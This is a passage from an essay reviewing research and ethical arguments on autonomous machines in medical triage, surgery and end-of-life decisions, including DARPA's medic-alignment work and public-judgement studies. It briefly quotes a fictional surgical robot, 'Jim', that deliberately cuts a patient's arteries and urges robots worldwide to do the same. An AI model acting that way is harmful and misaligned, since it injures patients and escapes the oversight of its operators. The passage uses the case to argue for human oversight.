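The other two attributes are easier to defend. Medics can reasonably differ about how much danger to accept, and about whether to stay with a patient or search for others, since they don't know how many others there are. But an attribute that is reasonable in a medic may not suit a robot. A medic who holds back under fire is protecting a human life. A robot that copied this caution could leave a casualty bleeding to protect equipment, although losing the only robot would also harm later patients.

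Medics seem more willing to accept colleagues' differences over personal risk than over group loyalty. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which medics were willing to delegate triage to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk, as long as they stayed within a professional range. Medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured their own group. A machine set to one medic's loyalties could therefore lose the trust of the next medic on duty.

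A medic's trust in a machine doesn't show that the machine triages well, because a biased medic may trust it for sharing the bias. If both always put comrades first, they are perfectly aligned and the medic may gladly delegate, but a more seriously wounded prisoner still has to wait. None of the trust studies measured whether patients would do better or asked them which medic's profile they would want.

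The programme's researchers recognise much of this. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation can amplify individual biases. For example, a machine matched to a medic who cares strongly about quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They also ask who would be accountable if a machine followed one person's style and departed from accepted standards. They say a medic's profile should complement military medical doctrine and never override it.

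DARPA built ethics advice into the programme from the start. It assigned the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and the Institute for Defense Analyses to provide experts on ethical, legal and social questions throughout the research. Cohn and colleagues likewise recommend considering these questions from the first stages of design and keeping decisions traceable. Adams and colleagues report tracking their design decisions for later reference. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), a podcast episode with several of the advisers, describes the aim as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The trust ratings and forced choices measure people's willingness to trust the AI, but they can't show whether that trust would be foolish.

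Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) offers another defence, describing the technology as supporting human judgement instead of overriding it. This is convincing when a medic sees the recommendation and can reject it. It is less convincing for the second phase, which Kitware describes as enabling delegation with the human off the loop. The only human judgement left then is the profile, which the medic supplied earlier by answering hypothetical questions. The value choice is therefore made at design time, when the target is set, and the medic may not realise how much will depend on their answers.

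Somebody also has to choose which attributes a machine may follow. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which sets out the general idea of steering a model towards different values, lists this as a limitation of the approach and notes that the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. In triage, designers could make it less arbitrary by having the machine apply doctrine first, ranking casualties by urgency and likely benefit. It would consult the medic's profile only when casualties were too close on these measures to separate. The thief would then come first under every profile. Even in a tie, designers could exclude merit and affiliation and have the machine choose at random.

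### Matching the reasons as well as the choices

A machine can make the same choice as a medic for a different reason. Keswani and colleagues argue that in many high-stakes settings people need AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that reports this reasoning truthfully. They call this cognitive alignment, and suggest that some people and organisations may be willing to trust only AI with this property to act for them in such settings.

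Two medics might both have a low affiliation score, one because she thinks favouring comrades is wrong and the other because he usually finds other facts more important. The distance formula treats them alike, although only the first would object to any use of unit membership. Keswani and colleagues call such refusals hard constraints, and want researchers to represent them separately from flexible preferences. They also cite interviews about allocating kidneys in which many people used rules with thresholds, which a weighted sum can't reproduce. The distance formula has a similar problem with a rule such as "never leave a patient who has stopped breathing".

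Kitware's language model writes reasons before each score, but those reasons may not be what produced the score. An investigator who can see which attribute decided the outcome still cannot be sure how the model arrived at the scores.

A medic's choices may also conflict with their reasons. Someone who believes in impartial care might still favour comrades when answering quickly. A machine that learned only from the choices would copy a habit the medic rejects. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people such conflicts and asking them whether to change the model or the decision. This could help in training emergency robots, because the medic has time to think at that stage.

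The evidence that people want cognitive alignment is preliminary. In a survey of 150 Americans, 87% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer AI with human-like reasoning to equally accurate alternatives, and a majority preferred it for medical allocation. But the survey described this AI as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person", not like the respondent, so the answers don't show that people want a copy of their own judgement, or that a medic should get one. Keswani and colleagues state that their results don't show that cognitive alignment is enough to justify using AI in such settings, and that its use also depends on ethical, legal and practical constraints.

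Others object that performance should matter more than a familiar way of thinking. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but reply that a machine that reasons like a person need not be less accurate. When accuracy and similarity conflict, a medic may do better with the more accurate machine. Suppose that 80 of 100 triage decisions depend on reading injuries correctly and 20 on values. One machine shares all the medic's values but misreads 15% of the injury cases, so it makes 12 choices that the medic would regret. Another misreads 5% of the injury cases and disagrees with the medic on five of the value cases, so it makes nine such choices.

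*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* develops this point formally, weighing an agent's values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Trusting a machine with every problem that might arise requires almost perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its knowledge, but delegating one kind of decision can be worthwhile despite substantial disagreement. By that reasoning, a medic could sensibly let a robot with different priorities look for hidden bleeding but refuse to let it decide whether a wounded prisoner should wait.

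## What do patients and the public accept from a machine?

When a medic delegates triage to a machine, the patients usually have no say, and they may not want a machine to do it. Some psychologists have asked the public whether machines should make moral decisions at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies suggesting that people don't want this in medicine, driving, law or the military, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. Other researchers describe a choice that a machine has already made and ask whether it was right. The answers to these two questions can differ, because someone can object to a machine making a decision and still agree with what it chose.

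### Sacrificing one person to save four

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge a human and a robot in the same moral dilemma. In this version of the trolley problem, four people will die unless the human or robot takes an action that kills one other person. Across two online experiments, 316 participants judged whether the sacrifice was permissible, whether the choice was wrong, and how much blame the human or robot deserved.

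*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarises results showing that participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save others. Far fewer people called the sacrifice wrong when a robot made it. Participants blamed humans considerably more for acting than for holding back, but they blamed robots almost as much for holding back as for acting.

In a follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz found a full reversal, with people blaming robots more for inaction and humans more for action. The reversal appeared in two of the three studies, and only for robots that looked mechanical. Looks also mattered in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, where participants condemned the sacrifice less when a human or an ordinary-looking robot made it than when a creepy-looking robot did.

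The blame pattern also appears in Japan, where *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found judgements parallel to those in the United States. Judgements of wrongness are less consistent. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites work by Komatsu in which neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people judged the action to be.

In the trolley problem, saving more lives also means acting instead of doing nothing, so these results could mean either that people want robots to save as many lives as possible or that they want robots to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* separates the two with a rescue in which doing nothing is not an option. A boating accident has left three people in freezing water, and the rescuer can save either an innocent fisherman or the two motorboaters who caused the accident. Across eight experiments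 with 3,752 people, participants generally judged a robot more favourably for saving the fisherman, even though this saved fewer lives.

### Medicating a patient who refuses

The trolley studies suggest that people will blame a robot for failing to act, but a medical robot may have to treat a patient against their will. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews of 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish care homes. An anthropologist read them a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient.

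Most residents reacted with fear or dislike, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many became so absorbed in this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When asked how they would feel about a human nurse doing the same thing, their answers differed. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would knowingly override the patient. Many others found a human less frightening, because the patient could ask for reasons and the nurse could check the order with the doctor. Two-thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, and many insisted that the robot was not responsible.

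The experiments used a similar story, set in 2035. A doctor orders a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, because the patient might be in danger without it. The nurse has information that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, then either forces the patient to take it or respects the patient's refusal. Participants rated the decision on ten items, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 7.

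| What the experiment tested | People analysed | Approval of forced medication |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the nurse is a human or a robot | 135 | 0.97 points lower for the robot |
| Whether the nurse is good at the job | 981 | 0.58 lower for a competent robot than for a competent human, and 0.68 lower for an incompetent one |
| Whether the patient is alive the next day | 267 | 0.56 lower for the robot if the patient lived, and 0.70 lower if the patient died |
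| Whether the doctor giving the order is a human or an AI | 500 | Lower for the robot whichever doctor gave the order |

The paper reports 2,150 participants, but these samples add up to 1,883. Overall, people preferred nurses who respected the refusal, whether human or robot, except that they preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow the doctor's order. When the nurse respected the refusal, people generally judged the robot about as favourably as the human. Approval was highest for a robot that disobeyed an AI doctor.

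The robot that respected the refusal also disobeyed an order and withheld a medicine the patient could do without. The experiments can't separate these features, so people may have approved of the robot's medical judgement as well as its respect for the patient. A care robot following the rules that Townsend and colleagues wrote would also have respected this patient's refusal, because it would override a refusal only when the medicine is critical. It is still unknown whether people would accept a robot using force to give a patient critical medicine.

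### Switching off life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 5,837 participants, about decisions for patients who could not express a wish. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake. A human or a robot doctor either switches off his life support or leaves it on.

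Among 628 English-speaking participants, approval of switching off life support was 0.76 points lower on a seven-point scale when a robot made the decision than when a human did. In a Czech sample of 301, the gap was 0.52 points. Neither experiment found a significant difference between human and robot when the decision was to keep life support on. Participants generally preferred switching it off, so they gave the robot lower approval even when it made the choice they favoured.

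Giving the AI an advisory role did not solve the problem. In two further experiments, a human doctor or an AI recommended switching off life support, and a second doctor or AI made the decision. People approved most when humans did both. Average approval of teams that included an AI, including those in which it only advised a human doctor, was 0.57 points lower in Finland and 0.77 points lower in an English-speaking sample. Another experiment, with 1,154 people, added a case in which a human advised a robot. Approval of switching off life support again fell as AI took over more of the process. A hospital that keeps a human in the loop therefore can't assume that the public will judge the decision as it would one made by doctors alone.

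Laakasuo and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and also when the patient was conscious and terminally ill, felt as if he was suffocating, and repeatedly asked to die. In the experiment with the conscious patient, 830 people judged a human or robot doctor who withheld treatment, withdrew a respirator, gave pain relief that proved fatal, or deliberately ended the patient's life with deep sedation.

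People approved less of the robot in every case except the withdrawal of the respirator, so the results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that the gap vanished for active euthanasia, including lethal injection. For the respirator, the estimated gap was 0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so there may have been no gap or one almost as large as in the first experiment. The gap also didn't vary significantly between the four treatments. A patient's request may make people more willing to accept a robot's decision, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

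The other condition also had an exception in an experiment with 1,089 people, who read about a doctor, human or robot, described as either highly competent or prone to mistakes. Participants judged the competent human and the competent robot about equally for switching off life support, but rated the competent robot 0.47 points lower for keeping it on. Competence therefore seems to explain part of the original gap, though not in a simple way.

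The last experiment tested whether explanations help. The 1,097 participants were told that an AI had switched off life support. The experiment varied the AI's past accuracy, from 77% to 97%, and whether it could explain its method. An explainable method raised approval by 0.21 points, about as much as a 12-percentage-point gain in accuracy, but the effect accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval. The experiment had no human doctor for comparison, so it can't show how much an explanation would narrow the gap in approval between an AI and a doctor.

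Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may want a robot to be cautious when they doubt its competence. Switching off life support by mistake is irreversible, while mistakenly leaving it on can be corrected. This explanation fits the first experiments, but none of the team's hypotheses held consistently across the series, and they describe the work as exploratory.

### Patients who might meet the robot

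The experiments mostly asked people to judge someone else's treatment. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) instead asked 50 recent surgical patients at a Nashville hospital about operations they might have themselves. In these operations, a robot would perform some actions or make some decisions without the surgeon's direct control.

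Of these patients, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such an operation. Well over 40% were highly willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14% would let it control decisions that could leave them disabled. All expected the surgeon to be physically present. They also worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over when one failed, which would make the surgeon's presence less useful as a safeguard.

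Patients also saw benefits in a robot that wouldn't get tired during a long operation and might bring specialist surgery to small hospitals. One patient had travelled four hours for an operation and liked the idea of having it in her own town. This wider access conflicts with the wish to have a surgeon in the room, at least where a robot is useful because no surgeon is available. DARPA's MASH programme, which aims to treat internal bleeding at the front line, is designed for that situation.

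With only 50 participants, the 56% result is compatible with support from about 42% to 70% among similar patients. Fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers contacted took part, and the interviewer began by describing some benefits of the technology. On the other hand, the researchers counted people who were "somewhat willing" as having low willingness, so the remaining 44% had not all rejected the robot.

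### Is a snap reaction a decision?

People who build self-driving cars have had to consider machines that make decisions faster than a human can think. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts for *'That's just weird'* about how a car deciding to kill differs from a driver deciding to kill. The experts develop or regulate these vehicles, or work in related fields.

Sixteen of them said that the car doesn't really decide, because its choices come from its designers or its data. Others thought a machine should not make such a choice because it lacks empathy and intuition. Some also disliked that every car would choose the same way, whereas human drivers' choices would vary. One expert wanted a human to approve either the action or the rule behind it. Approving a rule is a value choice made at design time, so it could satisfy this demand even when nobody has time to approve the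 action.

Some experts preferred the machine because people choose badly in haste. One argued that a driver's reflex is not a "real decision", while a car with better sensors could make one. Several of these experts doubted that cars were good enough yet. But one expert thought that a machine with more information and forethought should meet a higher standard than a driver, and another thought that a programmed response is closer to intent than a reflex is. If they are right, people can judge a robot more harshly than a human for the same choice without being prejudiced.

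These interviews show the range of arguments but not how common each one is, and most of the experts worked in Europe or the United States. A driver's reflex is also a poor model for much of medicine. A trauma surgeon, for example, also reacts quickly but draws on years of practice with similar injuries.

### Judging an emergency at leisure

None of these studies put people under the pressure of a real emergency. The trolley and sea-rescue stories describe urgent choices, but the people judging them are safe and have time to think. The life-support case is less urgent, since the man has been in a coma for five years. *When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) found that 20 people took longer over life-and-death dilemmas than over choices between truth and compassion. That study involved no robot and describes no time limit, but it suggests that people may judge such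 cases differently when rushed. The drone experiment with Belgian cadets did impose a deadline, but it measured the cadets' own choices, not their approval of a machine's.

A bigger problem is that most of the studies compare a robot with a human who is available to do the same thing. When a robot acts with the human out of the loop, the alternative is often a delay or no treatment. In the earlier model, where the chance of rescue falls by about 10% a minute, waiting ten minutes for a human leaves 37% of the original chance. Someone who prefers a human doctor in a story might well choose the robot if they knew how much waiting reduces the chance of rescue, but these studies did not offer that choice.

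The main findings on nurses and life support appeared among both Finnish and English-speaking participants, and the Czech experiment repeated the life-support result. But many participants came from paid online panels, others were visitors to Finnish libraries, and the Czech researchers also recruited at science-fiction conventions. None of the samples represents patients in poorer countries, where the alternative to a robot might more often be no doctor at all than a good one.

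### Approval and what is right

Low approval matters even if the machine's choices are sound, because patients may decline an implant or avoid a hospital, and relatives may try to stop a robot during a rescue. Designers can also act on some of the reasons people gave in the studies. For example, the care-home residents wanted someone to explain and check an order, so a hospital could give patients a person to call when a robot proposes treatment.

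But people's approval also depends on things that have no bearing on whether a choice was right. In the nursing experiment that varied the outcome, people judged every decision more harshly when the patient died, even though the patient died of a sudden illness that the story did not link to the nurse's decision. In the trolley studies, the robot's appearance changed how people judged it. A manufacturer could therefore raise approval by giving a robot a friendlier body, without improving its decisions.

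Popular preferences can also conflict with medical ethics. Saving the innocent fisherman first resembles the "merit focus" that DARPA's researchers measure in medics. That focus conflicts with impartial triage, no matter how many people favour it.

A majority cannot consent on behalf of an individual patient. Even if 56% of patients would accept a semi-autonomous operation, a surgeon still has to ask each patient for consent, which an unconscious casualty cannot give.

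## Must a human make life-and-death decisions in medicine?

The public is wary of medical machines, but that does not settle whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions. If a hospital always waits for a person to decide, some patients will die during the wait. Never waiting may lead the hospital to treat people against their will, or leave it unable to say who was responsible when a patient dies. In this section, a machine "decides" when it chooses what happens to a patient with the human out of the loop.

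### The case for letting a machine decide

The simplest argument is about delay, and it is the one behind the naloxone implant:

1. In some emergencies, the patient will die or suffer serious harm before any person can decide.
2. A machine at the patient's side can act in time, and is more likely to help than to harm.
3. Therefore, the machine should act without waiting.

The best reply is that the first premise is true less often than it seems. In the earlier model of asking or acting, a quick check can be worth the delay if the machine errs often enough, and internal bleeding often leaves time for a remote surgeon to approve a plan. The argument also covers only decisions that can't wait, so it could justify letting a robot clamp an artery immediately, but not letting it decide an hour later whether to amputate the leg.

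Another argument starts from Tolmeijer and colleagues' point that declining to act is also a moral choice. If designers make a robot wait for approval, they have chosen whatever happens during the wait. Banning machine decisions therefore needs as much justification as allowing them.

But many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) build this distinction into nonmaleficence, or "do no harm", which they consider the minimum principle for medical robots. Their example is a risky operation that could save a patient's limb but might harm the patient if it failed. Nonmaleficence alone favours not operating.

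Applying the principle strictly in emergencies can lead to more deaths. Suppose that 70 of 100 casualties with internal bleeding would die while waiting for a surgeon. A robot that operated on all 100 would save 40 of those 70 but kill five of the 30 who would have survived the wait, so deaths would fall from 70 to 35. Nobody knows beforehand who the five are, so the operation would halve each casualty's risk of death, and most would presumably want it. The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters much more when the robot harms one person to help another. Hutler and colleagues accept that medicine also includes a duty to provide aid, which can conflict with nonmaleficence.

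A third argument is that robots could operate on patients who have no surgeon within reach. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), by a group of surgeons and engineers based mainly in London, cites an estimate that the world needs 143.1 million more operations a year than it gets. For these patients, the alternative to a robot is no operation, so even a robot that is worse than a good surgeon could be worth having. DARPA's MASH programme is based on similar reasoning about soldiers at the front.

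But the robots may not reach these patients either. The London group warns that the technology is unaffordable for the health systems that would benefit most, and that firms sometimes test products in poorer countries to avoid stricter rules at home. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that a surgical robot often costs more than $1 million, plus maintenance. It also describes a surgeon in London who operated on the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away, with negligible delay. With a good connection, a human surgeon can operate on a patient who has no surgeon nearby.

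Machines also don't tire. Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, note that surgeons' exhaustion and fluctuating technical skill can affect patients. They report that the stitching robot STAR made fewer mistakes than human surgeons on artificial bowels. If machines are steadier and steadiness prevents errors, patients should do better with machines.

This follows only if the machine is doing the right thing. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues also describe TSolution One, a robot that carves bone for hip and knee replacements according to a plan and can't distinguish between types of tissue. It would follow a wrong plan as steadily as a right one, whereas a tired surgeon might notice the mistake. Better technique also need not mean better results for patients. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues,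 2024) reviews 66 works on the ethics of surgical robots. Many of them list expected benefits such as greater precision and fewer complications, but some find little robust evidence that robot-assisted surgery is better than keyhole or open surgery. Surgeons control these robots, so the finding doesn't show that autonomous ones would disappoint.

### Does the machine need moral reasoning?

Someone could accept all these arguments and still want the machine to be as simple as the naloxone implant. Scheutz and Malle, however, conclude that autonomous robots need moral competence, because cases will arise that nobody foresaw when writing fixed rules. Scheutz even calls morally competent robots "the only way to minimize human harm".

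The best-known reply is *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, by van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018). They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about more than safety and security, without real-time human input. They think the case for building one is weak and that safety is the better aim. Lift doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards, and nobody proposes that either should reason morally. If a machine is too unpredictable for a guard, people can restrict where it works. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this harms nobody because it can only play Go.

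Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, but its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's speech and breathing. Lives depend on these calls, but the operator makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want the development of commercial moral agents to stop until their supporters give better reasons for building them.

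Their alternative suits many medical devices, but it has two gaps in emergencies. Corti can leave the moral role to the operator on the line, but a robot alone with a casualty has no operator. Safety measures also can't settle what to do when every option leaves someone in danger. A guard can keep a robot from crushing a casualty's arm, but it can't determine which of two bleeding people the robot should help. Restricting where the robot works would avoid the problem, but it would also keep the robot out of the disasters where people want to use it.

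They also argue that Scheutz's position leads to absurdity. If any device that might cause harm needs moral reasoning, they say, and harm includes the misuse of personal data, then phones and kettles need it too. But Scheutz's argument concerns robots that choose between actions, which a kettle doesn't do.

Formosa and Ryan defend artificial moral agents in *Making Moral Machines* by answering objections point by point. They observe that a robot built only for safety is one of Moor's implicit ethical agents, which nobody objects to. Some critics say people will never agree on an ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that a machine for one field doesn't need universal agreement, and that medicine already has broad agreement on its main principles. Others say nobody can define ethics in code, and the paper replies that machines learned to play Go expertly even though nobody could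 write down how to do it.

Neither answer fully works for triage. People who agree on principles can still disagree about cases, as the ethicists who tested GenEth did, most often over treatment refusals. A Go program can learn from millions of games because each one ends with a clear winner, but there may be no agreed way to score a decision to treat one casualty first. Formosa and Ryan take a more defensible approach by asking which kind of moral agent is appropriate for which purpose, instead of arguing for or against all of them. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, found a similar spread of opinion in ten recent papers, of which one openly favoured building such agents, two opposed it, and seven took no side.

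The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey is one of the two opponents. As Reiter and colleagues report her argument, machines can only behave as if they cared about human lives, so words such as "moral" don't properly apply to their decisions. People design and train the machines, so they can't hand their responsibility over to them. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and B. J. Strawser similarly argue that robots can't make moral decisions for the right reasons, so giving them jobs that require moral judgement is morally problematic.

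One reply, which Reiter and colleagues take from Formosa and Ryan, is to judge machines by the consequences of their decisions. This is convincing for an overdose, because the implant's dose of naloxone works just as well even though the implant doesn't care whether its wearer lives. It is less convincing when treating one patient means leaving another. A medic who leaves one casualty to save another may hesitate, look for a way to save both, and go back to the first as soon as possible. Designers could program a robot to do all of this, but it would search only for the alternatives they had provided for, whereas a medic troubled by the choice has a reason to keep looking.

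### No one to blame, or the wrong person

The responsibility gap gives rise to a separate objection, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow pressed against autonomous weapons. In medicine it would run as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control.
2. An autonomous machine may harm a patient in a way that its designer, owner and supervisor could neither foresee nor control.
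3. The machine itself can't deserve blame.
4. So nobody is answerable for the harm, and it is wrong to let such a machine make life-and-death decisions.

The conclusion treats being answerable as a single thing, but an injured patient may want compensation, an explanation, a repair that protects the next patient, or for someone to be punished. Only punishment clearly requires a guilty person. A manufacturer or hospital can agree in advance to pay for harm that was nobody's fault, and Reiter and colleagues mention special liability insurance as one way to do this.

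People can also be answerable for the decision to use the machine. Hutler and colleagues propose a Partnership Principle, under which a person may work with an autonomous robot only if they know, or reasonably believe, that it won't violate that person's own moral, professional or legal obligations. A doctor who must respect patients' refusals of treatment can't escape that duty by sending a robot that ignores them. The principle closes much of the responsibility gap, but doctors need a lot of evidence to reasonably believe that a robot won't violate their obligations.

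Some gap in responsibility may remain, and we then have to decide how much closing it is worth. Suppose an emergency robot halves deaths from 20 to 10 in every 1,000 patients, but nobody deserves blame for some of the remaining ten. Insisting on human decisions so that someone could be blamed would mean ten more deaths, which seems hard to justify. But if manufacturers fix faults because they fear blame, removing that threat could also lead to deaths later, so investigators would need some other way to force repairs.

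The opposite danger is that blame lands on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made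 the accident worse, but engineers had designed the misleading control room, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

The medic in DARPA's MASH programme could end up in the same position, blamed for not switching off a robot that closed the wrong artery. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers a test of whether the person could, in practice, have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. The medic, who lacks a surgeon's judgement, would not have understood it well enough, and a surgeon watching a tool that cuts faster than anyone can react could not have acted differently. Blaming either of them would be unfair.

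Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, 2022) surveyed 2,191 people from 78 countries online to test how the public assigns blame. Respondents read five stories in which a patient was harmed and chose who was most responsible in each.

| What went wrong | What the robot decided | Who people blamed most |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cut a major blood vessel | Nothing | The operating surgeon (68%) |
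| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon the wrong position for a vessel | Nothing | The manufacturer (70%) |
| A robot misplaced a screw in the spine, although the surgeon had programmed it correctly | How to carry out the plan | The manufacturer (63%) |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the patient's pain got worse | The plan and how to carry it out | The surgeon (46%) |
| A robot using its own new technique couldn't manage a complication | Everything, in the researchers' classification | The manufacturer (37%), then the surgeon (33%) and the hospital (23%) |

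Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons even when they had no role in the decision, which supports the worry about crumple zones. The stories they used don't quite support that conclusion. In the last one, a surgeon refers the patient for the robotic operation, and a third of respondents may have blamed that choice. In the hip story, the surgeon recommended an operation that went to plan but didn't help, so blaming the surgeon isn't obviously unfair. Most people blamed the manufacturer in the spinal screw story, which is the better test because a surgeon was supervising while the robot made the mistake.

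Agreement among survey respondents fell as the robot took over. Nearly two-thirds or more agreed on each of the first three stories, but no party reached half in the last two. A real patient's family, hospital and manufacturer could be just as divided. None of the stories described a supervisor who had only seconds to step in, which is the situation where a crumple zone is most likely in an emergency.

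### Consent, skill and precaution

Other objections concern what patients and clinicians would lose. One is that a decision about a patient's life should come from a person who can understand what it means to the patient and answer the patient's questions. Jacobs, a trauma surgeon, describes how much it helped him as a patient to see his surgeon just before and after a major operation and to ask him questions on morning rounds. He thinks AI-generated answers erode the trust that this contact builds.

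Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023), in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?*, reply that patients often confuse wanting the doctor to feel something with wanting careful and kind treatment. They argue that a machine could provide such treatment without becoming irritable, and that surgeons have to set their emotions aside in the operating theatre anyway. That answers the objection for the operation itself. Most of what Jacobs valued took place before and after the operation, when a human could still talk with the patient.

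Consent raises a more specific problem. Jacobs wants patients to know who, or what, is operating on them and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Without that knowledge, they haven't agreed to a machine's decision. In an emergency, however, an unconscious patient can't agree to a doctor's decision either. Clinicians treat such patients on the assumption that they would want to be saved, and it is reasonable to extend that assumption to treatment by a machine when the alternative is death. It would not cover a planned operation, when there is time to ask, or a patient known to have refused.

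Clinicians may also lose skill, as the surgical patients in Nashville feared. Townsend (2025), in *The ethics of autonomous neurosurgical robots (ANRs)*, contrasts this risk, along with burnout and legal uncertainty, with the hope of greater precision and fewer complications. Each operation might go better with the robot while the hospital slowly loses the people who could take over if it fails. The repeated drills in robotic surgery suggest that training can slow this loss. The objection is weak at an aid post with no surgeon, because there is no surgical skill to lose.

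The most explicit case for keeping a surgeon comes from Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*. Jones is a children's surgeon, and Bramstedt heads bioethics at the drug company Roche. They start from the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before harm occurs. Surgical robots may behave in ways that nobody foresaw, the harm could be catastrophic, and so a surgeon should stay in the loop for now. Their HOT-Bot framework has three parts:

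- Humane: the robot must benefit patients, treat them fairly, and be safe and secure by design.
- Oversight: the surgeon can stop or override the robot at any time, and remains ultimately accountable.
- Transparency: labels and consent forms state what the AI does and what its limits are.

One argument for human oversight uses two fictional robots as examples. "Jasmine" completes a planned operation while the surgeon is out of the loop, but misses a treatable cancer next to the site. Six months later, the patient, who was never told that an AI-assisted robot would operate, returns with a much larger tumour. "Jim", which is connected to the internet, deliberately cuts the main artery and vein to the leg during a hernia repair and encourages other robots around the world to do the same, endangering more than 50,000 patients.

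A surgeon in the loop would help in both stories, but perhaps less than Jones and Bramstedt suggest. A human might also have missed Jasmine's tumour. A surgeon probably could not have reacted before the cut in Jim's case, though one in the room could have tried to stop the bleeding. A fixed boundary around the artery, or keeping the robots unconnected, would have done more to prevent the disaster. Making the surgeon ultimately accountable could also create a moral crumple zone, unless the surgeon can understand and stop what the robot does.

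Jones and Bramstedt give better guidance on uncertainty. A robot that finds a suspicious growth could remove it, ignore it or alert the surgeon, and they want robots to be able to report uncertainty about what to do. But they wrote their framework for hospitals where a surgeon can be consulted. A growth can usually wait for a surgeon's answer, while a torn artery often can't. If no surgeon is available, caution no longer means waiting but comparing the robot's possible mistakes with what the injury will do if nobody acts.

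Other surgical writers in 2026 took similar positions. The London group expects AI to outperform surgeons at predicting what will happen during an operation, but doubts that anyone will let it decide alone. First, if humans keep a role in the operating theatre, it will be unclear whether an error is the fault of the humans, the algorithm or the manufacturer. Second, AI trained on past data will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and new procedures. The third reason is that surgeons generally understand the situation best. The group favours a system in which AI lists possible next steps with their chances of success, and the surgeon selects one, changes it if necessary and carries it out.

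The point about emergencies is the most important of these because it challenges the idea that machines should take over when time is short. But some emergencies are familiar, such as ventricular fibrillation, which defibrillators have treated on their own for decades. The point is stronger for unfamiliar injuries. The worry about liability is weaker, since it arises from sharing decisions between people and machines, which is what the group recommends.

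Jacobs doesn't reject autonomous surgery, but he wants standards comparable to those in aviation, set before accidents make them unavoidable. His article appeared on the American College of Surgeons website, with a disclaimer that the views are his own. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, a news article in a medical journal, concludes that the surgeon in the room should probably have the final say. She also quotes a 2026 *JAMA* article describing surgeons' involvement in governing these tools as "scattered". Many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators, while technology developers are always present. If that is right, the companies that build the robots may have more influence over who decides than the surgeons who will be held responsible.

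### Four kinds of decision

These writers mostly discuss machines or operations in general, but the strength of their arguments depends on what the machine is deciding. The table gives a rough judgement for four kinds of case. It leaves out the loss of skill, which depends mainly on how often machines do the work.

| Argument | Rescuing one patient | Choosing between patients | Overriding a refusal | Ending treatment |
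|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting can kill | Strong | Strong | Strong only if the refusal may be invalid | Weak, unless someone else needs the same help |
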